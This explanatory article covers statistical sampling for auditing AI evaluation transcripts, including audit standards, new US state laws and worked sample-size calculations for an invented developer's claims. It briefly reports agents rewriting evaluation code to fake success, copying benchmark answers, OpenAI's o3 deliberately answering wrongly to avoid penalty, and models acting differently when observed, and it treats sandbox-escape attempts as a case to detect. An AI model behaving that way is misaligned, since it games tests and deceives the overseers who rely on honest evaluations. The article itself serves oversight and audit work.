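# Statistical sampling for inspecting large volumes of AI evaluation records

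## What evaluation records contain and who inspects them

Statistical sampling of AI evaluation records is a way to check an AI developer's claims about its tests when there are too many records to read in full. An outside inspector, who may be a regulator, auditor or independent evaluator, selects a small share of the records at random, reads them closely, and uses them to draw conclusions about the rest. Financial auditors, factory buyers and drug trial sponsors have long used samples, but AI evaluation has no agreed version of the practice. Evaluators in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* say their field has no standards for how they work with developers or what their reports include.

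Developers run evaluations to learn what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, and how it behaves, such as whether it lies. When they release a model, they often publish the main results in a document called a system card. Much of a system card consists of summary claims, which condense many individual results into a rate, an average or an assertion that something never happened. NPR notes that the cards can give little detail about how the developer reached those results.

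### From a test run to a published claim

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools as well as writing text. It is tested on tasks, such as repairing a fault in a program, from a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with their solutions. An evaluation harness, the software that runs the test, sets up a closed-off computing environment for the agent, tracks its calls to the model and grades the results. A scaffold around the model supplies the tools, the standing prompts and the loop that feeds results back. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe these parts in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They note that an inspector may struggle to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw, because its instructions come partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model's provider. The task itself can also be wrong.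 On τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers, the researchers found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had lowered results by nearly 50%, on a measure that credits an agent only with tasks it completes in all five attempts.

The agent then works in a loop. The model produces text, often with a chain of reasoning, and usually calls a tool to run a command, open a file or search the web. The model receives the result and takes the next step, until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. An agent that runs out of time ten minutes before finishing gets the same score as one that was never on track. Faulty tools also distort results. In some of the evaluations Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, errors in tool use accounted for more than half the failed tasks.

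The evaluation transcript is the stored record of one run: the instructions, the model's outputs and actions, and the final answer. It is the closest record an inspector has of what happened, but whoever set up the logging decided what to keep, and whoever holds the file can alter or delete it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes tests by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce in which models behaved slightly differently depending on who they thought they were talking to. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, so even a complete transcript can lack evidence of that recognition.

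A grader turns the transcript, or often only the final answer, into a score. The grader may be a program that compares the answer with a key or runs tests on the repaired code, another language model with a list of criteria, or a person. Grading errors can raise or lower scores. Agents have rewritten evaluation code so that it reported success whatever they had done, and a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks from the evaluation nonprofit METR, made Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 look 16% weaker than it was. A developer that wants its model to look capable has more reason to look for bugs that lower scores than for bugs that raise them. In a test of dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring, it has more reason to look for bugs that raise scores. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that the log include what the grader saw, its criteria and its decision, because without these an inspector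 can re-grade a run but cannot find out why it received its original grade.

Most agent benchmarks score each run only as pass or fail. An agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a code repository, and an agent that copied the fix from the project's later history gets the same credit as one that worked it out.

Finally, the developer gathers the scores into a table and bases a claim on it. The developer must decide whether a refusal counts as a failure, whether a crashed run counts at all, whether to report the average of ten attempts or the best of them, and which version of the model the figure describes. Each choice may be defensible, and each can change the reported figure. Selective omission, which means leaving out runs or whole evaluations because of their results, is also easiest at this step. An error, meaning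 a transcript whose correct reading contradicts what the developer recorded or claimed about it, can arise at any step in the process.

### Why nobody can read all of it

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so developers need to run each task several times to estimate a rate reliably. They may also repeat the evaluation for each new version of the model, sometimes with and without its safeguards. Two hundred tasks, each attempted ten times on five versions, produce 10,000 transcripts, which may be summarized in a single line of a table.

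Long transcripts are also harder to inspect. According to Kirgis and colleagues, runs range from a handful of model calls to thousands of steps, sometimes with subordinate agents or parallel branches, and a single agent may go through millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so a transcript of one million tokens holds about 750,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need 50 hours to read it.

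Outside evaluators have had less time than that for an entire assignment. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates the biology capabilities of models, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before release but received four, according to a disclosure that NPR cites. The disclosure follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions for evaluators. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio was assessing the model, not auditing OpenAI's records, but an inspector who spent four eight-hour days only reading would cover about 640,000 tokens, less than two-thirds of a single million-token transcript.

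Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, tells Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Sampling partly addresses this complaint, because an inspector can check a stated rate by reading a manageable number of the million documents. The inspector still needs access to engineers who can explain, for example, why a batch of runs crashed.

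### The basic vocabulary of sampling

Suppose a developer ran a test 1,000 times and hands over 900 transcripts. The population is all the runs that the summary claim is about, whether or not the developer handed them over, so here it is 1,000 runs. The sampling frame is the list the inspector draws from, which here has 900 runs. A random sample lets the inspector draw conclusions about the 900 runs in the frame, but not about the missing 100. If the developer held those back because they went badly, reading more of the 900 will not help the inspector assess the full 1,000.

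Sampling risk is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion because the inspector examined only some of the records. Someone who reads 50 of the 900 may miss every faulty one by bad luck. This risk shrinks as the sample grows and disappears when the inspector reads the whole frame. If the sample is drawn at random, the inspector can also calculate the risk before starting, which is the main reason to prefer a random sample to one chosen by an experienced reader.

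Non-sampling risk is the risk of a wrong conclusion from any cause other than sampling. The reader may misjudge a transcript, the developer may have altered a file, or the list of records may be incomplete. A larger sample does not fix these problems, and it can make misjudgments more likely because a reader with 500 transcripts will read each one faster than a reader with 50.

### Three older practices

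A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of misstatements large enough to mislead the people who rely on them. Because checking every payment is impractical, the auditor picks entries from the ledger and traces each to an invoice, a contract or a bank confirmation. The auditor also traces delivery notes to the ledger to find transactions the company never entered. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an advocacy group's overview of new state laws, uses accounting firms as the model for AI auditors because such firms stake their reputation on what they sign. Arthur Andersen collapsed as a result of approving Enron's books. The comparison fits the auditor's methods better than the circumstances, because a bank can confirm a balance from its own records, but nobody outside an AI developer may have a second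 copy of a test transcript.

Acceptance sampling comes from manufacturing. A buyer tests a fixed number of components from a lot of several thousand and counts the defective ones. The buyer accepts the lot if the count does not exceed a limit both sides knew beforehand, and otherwise rejects it. Because the same supplier makes repeated deliveries, the rules can become stricter after bad lots and looser after a run of good ones.

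In a clinical trial, the sponsor (usually the drug's manufacturer) sends monitors to the participating hospitals to compare the data each hospital reported with its patients' medical records. Many sponsors once had monitors check nearly every entry. Regulators now encourage them to concentrate on the data and hospitals where a mistake would do the most harm to patients or to the trial's result.

### Who may inspect, as of late 2026

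The law on outside inspection is new, and most of it is not yet in force. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that California's earlier frontier AI act, New York's amended RAISE Act and portions of the European Union's AI Act generally have developers assess their own risks and disclose how they handle them. Illinois added independent verification in July 2026.

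The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as Senate Bill 315, requires audits only of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year. From 2028, each of them must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the company published under the Act. The Act does not mention transcripts, but the section on safety frameworks requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The wording leaves unclear whether the auditor can see the records behind those summaries. An auditor could argue that nobody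 can check a summary without them, and a developer could answer that the audit concerns only whether it published a framework and followed it.

Even if the auditor wins that argument, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may insist that the auditor read everything on its premises, to protect trade secrets and security. The auditor would then have to draw the sample, read it and record each judgement on the spot, and might not be able to see a disputed transcript again. The Act requires the developer to keep the audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but does not require it to keep the raw test records, so the transcript may no longer exist.

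The Act sets no rule on sampling, but it requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The accounting profession's standards include rules on sampling, so an auditor may feel bound to apply them. The audit report must describe the auditor's method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. Because the company has to publish a redacted copy, critics would have some chance of noticing a poor sample.

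Two new California laws regulate AI auditors but don't require developers to hire one. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must submit their proposed metrics and methodologies, which could include a sampling plan. The second, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), sets up a public registry by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing the controls that state law requires for AI systems. Neither law requires developers to keep transcripts or give anyone access to them, and neither sets rules for sampling.

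Two provisions of AB 1405 nonetheless affect anyone who samples records. A registered auditor must report material gaps in the available evidence or access, so an auditor who learns that a developer ran 1,000 tests within the audit's scope but produced 900 records must report that in writing. The auditor must also keep, for at least ten years, the documentation that shows the basis of the results. This second duty could be awkward for anyone trying to satisfy both states with one inspection, because the Illinois statute lets the developer forbid the auditor from copying or retaining materials.

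New York has no counterpart to the Illinois audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Because the RAISE Act does not require an audit, there is no auditor to whom a sampling rule could apply. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers engage outside evaluators but does not require it, NPR reports. Instead, Articles 91 and 92 allow the European Commission to request documentation and further information from the provider of a general-purpose model (one with many different uses) and to evaluate the model, with independent experts if it wishes. Those powers would seem to cover a request for transcripts, although the two articles do not mention transcripts or prescribe a sampling method.

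The rest is voluntary. At the White House in September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. The accord has no legal force, so the records an evaluator may open depend in practice on the terms the company accepts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power in these dealings.

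Anthropic has promised more than the accord does. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier companies embed outside evaluators among their staff. He offered evaluators at Anthropic the right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. That access would presumably include raw transcripts, which none of the American statutes expressly guarantees. Anthropic soon named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies, and NPR found no mention of the possible conflict in either firm's press releases. Sam Altman of OpenAI has expressed interest in a similar arrangement.

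Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from what its evaluators publish, but it could not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko she expects such redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An embedded inspector might therefore read every transcript in a sample without anyone outside the company being able to check their work.

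The debate over the proposal has also touched on sampling, though of model behaviour rather than evaluation records. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts the value of having people judge random interactions, because this does not reveal new kinds of problem before they occur. His objection is a good one against sampling to discover problems, but it is much weaker against sampling to check a figure that a developer has already published.

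A right to inspect also does not ensure that anyone acts on the result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 had no public record of a specific and proportionate response that the company attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, and a study of public documents cannot distinguish those cases from neglect. The study recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as drugs, transport and finance.

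## Turning a summary claim into a statement a sample can test

Published claims about AI models often lack the detail needed to check them. In *From Claim to Check* (ICML 2026), Chaudhury used a six-part reproducibility checklist to assess whether a reader could validate 61 claims, drawn from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only what the developers had released alongside them. Only 21%, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the evaluation's context. Chaudhury presents the work as a proof of concept, and with so few claims, these obstacles matter more than the exact percentage.

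A larger study from the same conference, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, reached a similar conclusion. It rated 412 claims from 68 model cards (the documents that accompany a released model) and 24 benchmark reports, and found good support for 38.1% of all the claims and 26.3% of the safety claims. The records behind a claim are usually unavailable too. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of claims about models shrunk to run more cheaply, found that none of 16 eligible sources had released the model's individual outputs on the tasks in question.

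An inspector with a right of access can ask for the procedure and the records. Ambiguous wording is harder to fix, because reading more records won't show which of two meanings the developer intended. The inspector and the developer have to agree on a precise statement before anyone draws a sample.

### An invented submission

Suppose a developer gives an inspector two million evaluation transcripts with their scores. The developer is invented, and so is every figure about its submission. In 1,900,000 of the transcripts, which record misuse tests, the developer sent the model one harmful request and a grader marked the reply as compliance or refusal. The other 100,000 record agent runs, made up of 500 tasks with 200 attempts each. The developer makes three summary claims:

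- Claim A: the model complied with 0.5% of harmful requests (9,500 of 1,900,000).
- Claim B: no agent run tried to leave its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment in which the agent works.
- Claim C: agents solved 30% of attempts (30,000 of 100,000).

Claim A is a rate. One mislabelled transcript barely changes it, so the inspector needs to know roughly how many are mislabelled. Claim B is that no escape attempts occurred, so a single one refutes it. Claim C is an average across 500 tasks. It can be calculated much like a rate because each attempt is either solved or unsolved, but a single error can affect many attempts. A wrong answer key for one task can invalidate the scores for all 200 attempts at it and change claim C by up to 0.2 percentage points.

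### What to settle before drawing the sample

The inspector first chooses the unit, the single thing to draw and judge. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530* (2011), New Zealand's version of the international standard on audit sampling, lets auditors use either physical items, such as cheques or invoices, or individual units of money. An inspector of evaluation records can choose a run, a task or a step within a run.

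The choice of unit affects what a claim means. Agents would succeed on 30% of attempts if they solved 150 of the 500 tasks every time and the other 350 never, or if they solved every task 60 times out of 200. Claim C is about attempts, so the unit is one attempt. The inspector should still record which task each attempt belongs to, because errors may cluster by task.

The phrase "harmful requests" in claim A is similarly ambiguous. Suppose the developer wrote 19,000 different requests and sent each one 100 times. The 9,500 compliances could come from 95 requests that worked every time, or from 9,500 requests that worked once each. The rate per test is 0.5% in both cases, but in the second case an attacker who kept retrying could get an answer to half of the requests. The inspector should ask the developer to confirm that claim A counts tests rather than distinct requests.

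The natural unit for claim B is a whole run. If runs average 100 steps, the agent records contain ten million steps, and a lone escape attempt would be one of them. An inspector who sampled individual steps would be very unlikely to find it, and might not recognise it without the steps before and after.

The inspector then needs to define the population by finding out which version of the model each claim describes, which dates it covers and whether crashed runs count. XRB also expects auditors to obtain evidence that the population they sample from is complete.

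The inspector then defines an error. XRB asks for a definition that includes every condition relevant to the purpose of the test and no others. In one of its examples, a payment is posted to the wrong customer's account. This doesn't change the total that customers owe, so an auditor testing that total may decide not to count it as an error, though it could still be a sign of fraud. Similarly, if the developer filed a solved attempt under the wrong task, the figure in claim C would still be 30%.

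Claims A and B need harder decisions. A model might refuse to explain how to make a poison and then describe the main ingredients in general terms. An agent might check whether it has an internet connection, request a blocked web page that its task mentioned, or search for a flaw in the sandbox software. Reasonable people could disagree about which of these actions count as "tried to leave", and an inspector who decides after reading the sample could be accused of choosing the result.

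Kirgis and colleagues wrote a definition of this kind for τ-Bench Airline, the simulated customer-service test, to decide whether a failed run was the agent's fault or the test's. A reader following their procedure blames the agent if it clearly broke the airline's written policy or ignored the customer's main requirements. Otherwise the reader looks for a fault in the test, such as an answer key that conflicts with the policy, disagrees with the database, or accepts only one of several reasonable readings of the request. The researchers advise starting with a broad question, reading examples to narrow it, and then checking the finished rules on transcripts that were not used to write them. An inspector who follows this advice needs a separate batch of transcripts for drafting the rules, and that batch should not count towards the sample.

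Some transcripts in a sample will be lost, corrupted or redacted. If an auditor cannot examine an item and has no suitable alternative check, XRB requires the auditor to count it as wrong. But when the auditor is testing amounts of money, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the regulator of American company audits, allows the auditor to leave the item alone if counting it as wrong would not change the conclusion. The auditor should still ask why the item was unavailable and what that implies about the integrity of management. Rules like these remove the advantage of losing an unfavourable transcript. They could be harsh on a developer with a good security reason for a redaction, so the auditor and developer should agree beforehand on an alternative check, such as reading the full version on the developer's premises.

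The tolerable error rate is the highest rate at which the inspector would still accept the claim. An inspector who borrows this rate from accounting can easily set it too high. For tests of a company's internal controls, such as a rule that a manager approves every payment, PCAOB suggests that a tolerable rate of 5% or less may be reasonable if auditors rely mainly on the sample, and 10% or more if they have other evidence. PCAOB points out that a payment with no recorded approval may still be correct, but in claim A each error is a wrong result. If 5% of the 1,890,500 recorded refusals (94,525) were really compliances, the true compliance rate would be about 5.5%, eleven times the published figure.

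Working backwards from the claim is safer. Suppose the inspector would still accept claim A if the true rate were 1%, or 19,000 compliances. If the 9,500 compliances the developer reported are genuine, the inspector can tolerate another 9,500 among the recorded refusals, or about 0.5% of them. Claim B is strictly true only if there are no errors, which only reading every run could show. An inspector who samples therefore has to choose a small error rate to rule out and state that rate in the conclusion.

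Finally, the inspector decides how much sampling risk to accept. The PCAOB distinguishes the risk of incorrect acceptance, where the sample supports a figure that is materially wrong, from the risk of incorrect rejection, where the sample suggests that a sound figure is materially wrong. Auditors worry more about incorrect acceptance because it may lead to no further work, while an incorrect rejection usually leads to extra work that reveals the mistake. The PCAOB gives 5% as an example of a low risk of incorrect acceptance.

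The tolerable rate and the accepted risk largely determine the sample size. In one of PCAOB's examples, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% deviation rate and finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of the true rate being above 5% is acceptably low. If 5% of a large set of records were wrong, a random sample of 60 would contain no errors about 4.6% of the time. PCAOB also warns against carrying risk levels from one field to another, because a financial audit combines many related tests. An inspector who has only the sample as evidence has reason to accept less risk than an auditor.

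With a 5% risk of incorrect acceptance and limits chosen for illustration, the three claims become statements that a sample can test:

| Claim | Kind | Unit | Statement to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rate | One misuse test | The model complied in no more than 1% of the 1,900,000 tests |
| B | Absence | One whole agent run | Fewer than 0.1% of the 100,000 runs (100 runs) contain an attempt to leave the sandbox |
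| C | Average | One attempt, with its task noted | Agents solved between 28% and 32% of the 100,000 attempts |

### What auditors check separately

A company that publishes accounts makes several assertions about every figure, and auditors test them separately because each can be false while the others are true. Student guidance from the accountancy body ACCA explains the current international list. PCAOB's *AS 1105* gives American auditors a different list, but lets them use another set if it identifies the kinds of misstatement that might arise. An inspector of evaluation records can adapt four of the assertions.

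Occurrence means that a recorded event happened and concerns the company being audited. An auditor tests this by tracing a ledger entry back to its supporting documents. Similarly, the inspector would pick a row from the score table and trace it to a transcript and to the log of the machine that ran the test. The inspector might find that two of the 200 attempts at a task are copies of one transcript, or that the developer ran one of the attempts on an earlier version of the model.

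Accuracy means that the recorded amount is right. ACCA's suggested tests include redoing the calculations on invoices. The equivalent for an evaluation record is to regrade the transcript, which might show that the agent's repair broke the program even though the grader recorded a success.

Classification means that the entry is in the right category. In accounting, a company might book raw materials as repairs. Similarly, AI evaluations often count refusals as failures. Kirgis and colleagues describe a cybersecurity evaluation in which researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute were underestimating models because some had refused the task and others had stopped trying without saying so. For claim A, the risk is that a test crashed before the model replied and the developer filed it as a refusal, which would make the model look safer than the evidence warrants.

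Completeness means that nothing is missing. Auditors check for this in the opposite direction, from the supporting documents to the ledger. The inspector likewise has to start from a reference list of runs that was produced independently of the submission, such as billing records, and look for each run among the two million transcripts the developer handed over.

### Which side the errors are on

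The PCAOB tells auditors that the relevance of their evidence depends partly on whether they designed the test to find overstatement or understatement. The same applies to evaluation scores. Because developers look harder for errors that hurt their results, the errors left in the records are more likely to favour them, whether or not anyone intended those errors.

For claim A, a low rate is reassuring, so the errors to worry about are compliances wrongly recorded among the 1,890,500 refusals. If 1% of those refusals are wrong, the true compliance rate is about 1.5%, three times the published one. Correcting errors among the 9,500 recorded compliances would only lower the rate, so reading those records can't show that the published rate is too low, even though they are few and obviously interesting. For claim B, the developer has implicitly recorded all 100,000 runs as clean, so the only possible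 error is a run that was not clean.

For claim C, the answer depends on why the developer ran the tests. A developer selling a coding agent benefits from false successes, so the inspector should concentrate on the 30,000 attempts recorded as solved. Kirgis and colleagues collected several examples of agents earning successes without doing the work. Agents given security puzzles found the solutions in online write-ups. Others, asked to research factual questions on the web, came across the benchmark's data and copied the answers. One agent "reproduced" a figure from a scientific paper by reading text files instead of running the code as instructed. If 10% of the recorded successes were of this kind, the true figure for claim C would be 27%.

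Now suppose the 500 tasks test whether agents can break into computer networks. A low score is reassuring, but it may understate what the agents can do, and any such errors would be among the 70,000 recorded failures. An agent may have failed because the test environment lacked necessary software. Researchers at Transluce raised performance on one cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing missing packages. An agent may also fail on purpose. In tests by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer science questions wrongly because it would be penalised for doing too well. If the agent could have completed the task in 10% of the recorded failures, the true figure for claim C would be 37%.

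Kirgis and colleagues suggest counting a suspicious behaviour separately among successes and failures. If agents cheat often but nearly always fail, the cheating does little to inflate the score, though it may still matter a great deal for safety, which would be a separate claim.

Incentives only suggest where to look first. A scoring bug at METR made Sonnet 4.5 look weaker than it was, but METR was testing another company's model, so a wish to sell the model can't explain the mistake. The inspector should therefore also read some transcripts from the less suspicious side to find out whether the suspicion was right.

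### When accurate records give a misleading score

A developer can store every transcript faithfully, apply its grading rules correctly and add up the scores without a mistake, and still publish a misleading number if the test doesn't measure what it should. Sampling directly checks whether the summary matches the records, but it is less help in finding this problem.

τ-Bench Airline illustrates the difference. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that agents almost never solved and that more capable agents failed relatively more often, since a fair test should not produce that pattern. They gave two language models the transcripts and answer keys, without the scores, and asked whether the agents' answers deserved credit. The researchers then checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine the answer key was inconsistent with the airline's policy, in eight the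 instructions were ambiguous, and eight had database or grading errors, including one in which the grader rejected correct cancellations because of a mistake in the data format.

When the researchers excluded the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. If every task carries equal weight, those averages imply a success rate of only about 1.6% on the excluded tasks. Removing half the tasks roughly doubles an average when agents can almost never pass the removed ones. The increase shows that the original score was misleading, but not how agents would have done on repaired versions of those tasks.

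The grader for CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, and the measured accuracy of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was 17% too low. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring was wrong. METR also added 73 tasks. On the new set, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon, the length in human working time of tasks the model completes half the time, rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new set of tasks and to chance, so the corrections alone do not account for the increase.

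A sample of transcripts can reveal this kind of fault, because the transcript often shows the agent giving a sensible answer that the grader rejects. The chance of finding one depends on how widespread the fault is. If half the tasks behind claim C were as faulty as those in τ-Bench Airline, an inspector who read 100 randomly chosen failures would find dozens of examples. If only one task in 500 was faulty, the inspector would probably miss it. Sorting the tasks by success rate, as Kirgis and colleagues did, takes almost no effort and would show which tasks to examine first.

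The inspector should count scores that break the developer's own grading rules separately from scores that follow those rules but are unfair. A developer can fix the first kind by correcting the score and recalculating the average. If the task itself is faulty, the developer may have to repair it and run it again, and the old transcripts may be poor evidence of what the agent can do.

Other weaknesses are harder to see in the records. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* distinguishes a criterion, which a test can measure directly, from a construct, which is too abstract to measure directly. The share of attempts solved is a criterion, and a developer who infers from it that a model is "good at software engineering", which is a construct, needs further evidence. In research by METR that Kirgis and colleagues cite, about half of the program repairs that passed the tests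 in SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, would not have satisfied the people who maintain the software. An inspector reading those transcripts might have had doubts about the quality of the code, but measuring the problem required the maintainers' judgment.

Claim A has a similar weakness. If the developer's harmful requests were cruder than those of real attackers, the model might comply much more often in real use, even if the grader marked all 1,900,000 replies correctly. Reading the sample would give the inspector a good idea of what the requests were like, but someone with experience of such attacks would have to write better ones and run new tests to find out how the model responds to them.

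## What a random sample can and cannot show

Once the inspector and the developer have agreed on what counts as an error, the inspector can draw transcripts at random and read them. If the developer keeps good records, the sample may well contain no errors. How much the inspector can conclude from an error-free sample depends mainly on how many transcripts are in it.

### The chance of a clean sample

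Suppose that a share p of a very large set of transcripts is wrong. Each transcript drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − p, so n transcripts are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. If 1% of the transcripts are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain no wrong transcripts with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

If 1% or more of the transcripts were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no errors. An inspector who finds no errors in 300 randomly sampled transcripts can therefore reject error rates of 1% or more at the usual 95% confidence level. For an error-free sample of n transcripts, the upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes (1 − p)^n equal to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

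Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. If a surgeon has performed an operation 300 times without a particular disaster, the risk of that disaster could still be as high as 1%.

The rule also explains the audit standard's example of 60 clean items, because three divided by 60 is the tolerable rate of 5%. The PCAOB adds that an auditor who finds two or more deviations in the 60 may conclude that the risk is unacceptably high. If 5% of all items were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer deviations about 42% of the time, so finding two is very weak evidence that the true rate is lower. The example does not cover a single deviation. At the same 5% rate, a sample would contain one or none about 19% of the time, well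 above the 5% to 10% risk that the PCAOB suggests for tests of controls.

AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the American accountants' professional body, lists sample sizes for auditors who expect no deviations and accept a 5% risk. They need 149 items for a tolerable deviation rate of 2%, 59 for 5% and 29 for 10%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for n, where p is the tolerable rate, and rounding up gives the same numbers.

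### Why the size of the population hardly matters

An inspector who wants to estimate a rate does not need a much larger sample from two million transcripts than from 20,000. In one example from the AICPA guide, the auditor needs 64 items from a population of 100, 87 from 500, and 93 from either 5,000 or 100,000. The guide suggests treating any population above 5,000 as if it were infinite.

The formula (1 − p)^n assumes that every draw has the same chance of hitting an error. But the inspector does not put a transcript back after reading it, so each clean reading slightly raises the share of errors in what remains. The hypergeometric calculation accounts for this exactly. If N transcripts contain d errors, the first draw is clean with probability (N − d)/N. If the first is clean, the second is clean with probability (N − d − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The chance of a clean sample is the product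 of n such fractions.

If 1% of the transcripts are wrong, a random sample of 300 will include none of the wrong ones 2.8% of the time when there are 1,000 transcripts, 4.88% when there are 100,000, and 4.90% when there are 1,890,500, the number of recorded refusals in the invented submission. The total makes little difference once it is much larger than the sample, because removing 300 transcripts then hardly changes the proportion of wrong ones among those left.

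The number of errors at a given error rate does depend on population size. A 1% rate means 10 bad transcripts in the smallest of these populations and 18,905 in the largest.

### Claim A: a low rate

To check the claimed compliance rate of 0.5%, the inspector reads 300 of the recorded refusals and finds that all 300 are correct.

Up to about 1% of the refusals, or about 18,900 transcripts, could still be wrong. With the 9,500 compliances the developer reported, that would make the true rate about 1.5%, three times the published one. The inspector had planned to test whether the rate was no more than 1%, and 300 readings without an error are not enough to show that. About 600 would be enough, because they would limit wrong refusals to about 0.5%.

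If the inspector wants to limit the error to a tenth of the claim, so that the true rate is no higher than 0.55%, at most 950 of the refusals, or about 0.05%, could be wrong. The inspector would need to read about 6,000 refusals without finding a wrong one. A bound ten times tighter requires ten times as much reading.

Claim C, that agents solved 30% of 100,000 attempts, takes much less reading to check. The true figure can be below 28% only if more than 2,000 of the 30,000 recorded successes (6.7%) are false. Reading about 44 randomly chosen successes and finding no false ones would rule that out. The true figure can be above 32% only if more than 2,000 of the 70,000 recorded failures (2.9%) are wrong, which would take about 104 randomly chosen failures with no errors to rule out. Each test has its own 5% risk of missing that many errors.

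These numbers apply only if the inspector finds no errors, which may be optimistic. Suppose a grader mislabelled 0.1% of the refusals in claim A, well within the tolerable 0.5%. A sample of 600 would contain no errors only 55% of the time, so an inspector who required an error-free sample would often reject an acceptable claim. If the inspector instead reads about 950 transcripts and allows one error, the protection against a bad claim is about the same, and the chance of accepting this good one rises to about 75%. The AICPA guide also uses larger samples when the auditor expects deviations. For a tolerable rate of 5%, the sample size rises from 59 when the auditor expects none to 181 at an expected rate of 2% and 361 at 3%.

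The inspector has to choose the number of permitted errors before reading any transcripts. Adding transcripts until the result looks acceptable raises the risk of accepting a bad claim above the intended 5%.

### Claim B: something that never happened

Claim B is that no agent tried to leave its sandbox in any of the 100,000 runs. Suppose an agent did try in 10 of them. The inspector needs to know the sample's detection power, which is the probability that the sample includes at least one instance of a problem that affects a stated number of runs.

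Here it is easier to start from the 10 bad runs than from the draws. If the inspector reads n of the N runs, each bad run escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, and all d of them escape with probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. With 300 readings this is 0.997^10, or about 97%, so the inspector has only a 3% chance of finding an escape attempt. To reduce the chance of missing them all to some value b, the inspector sets (1 − n/N)^d equal to b and solves for n:

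n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

With N = 100,000, d = 10 and b = 0.05, n is about 26,000.

| Escape attempts among 100,000 runs | Chance that 300 readings include one | Readings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 3% | 25,887 |
| 100 | 26% | 2,952 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 300 |

If a run took half an hour to read, 26,000 runs would take 13,000 hours, or six and a half years of full-time work for one person. Showing only that fewer than 100 runs contain an attempt would still take about nine months. A random sample can therefore show that escape attempts are not common, but a sample of any practical size gives almost no evidence about whether there were a few. An inspector who cares about a few attempts has to focus on the runs where they are most likely.

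The same formula is standard in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether anyone has secretly removed nuclear material from a civilian plant. IAEA (1982), a technical manual from the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the example of a fuel plant with 12,000 containers, each holding about 20 kg of uranium. The inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one defective container if 1,500 kg is missing. A thief tampering with as few containers as possible would empty 75, so d is 75 and the inspectors need to check 470 containers.

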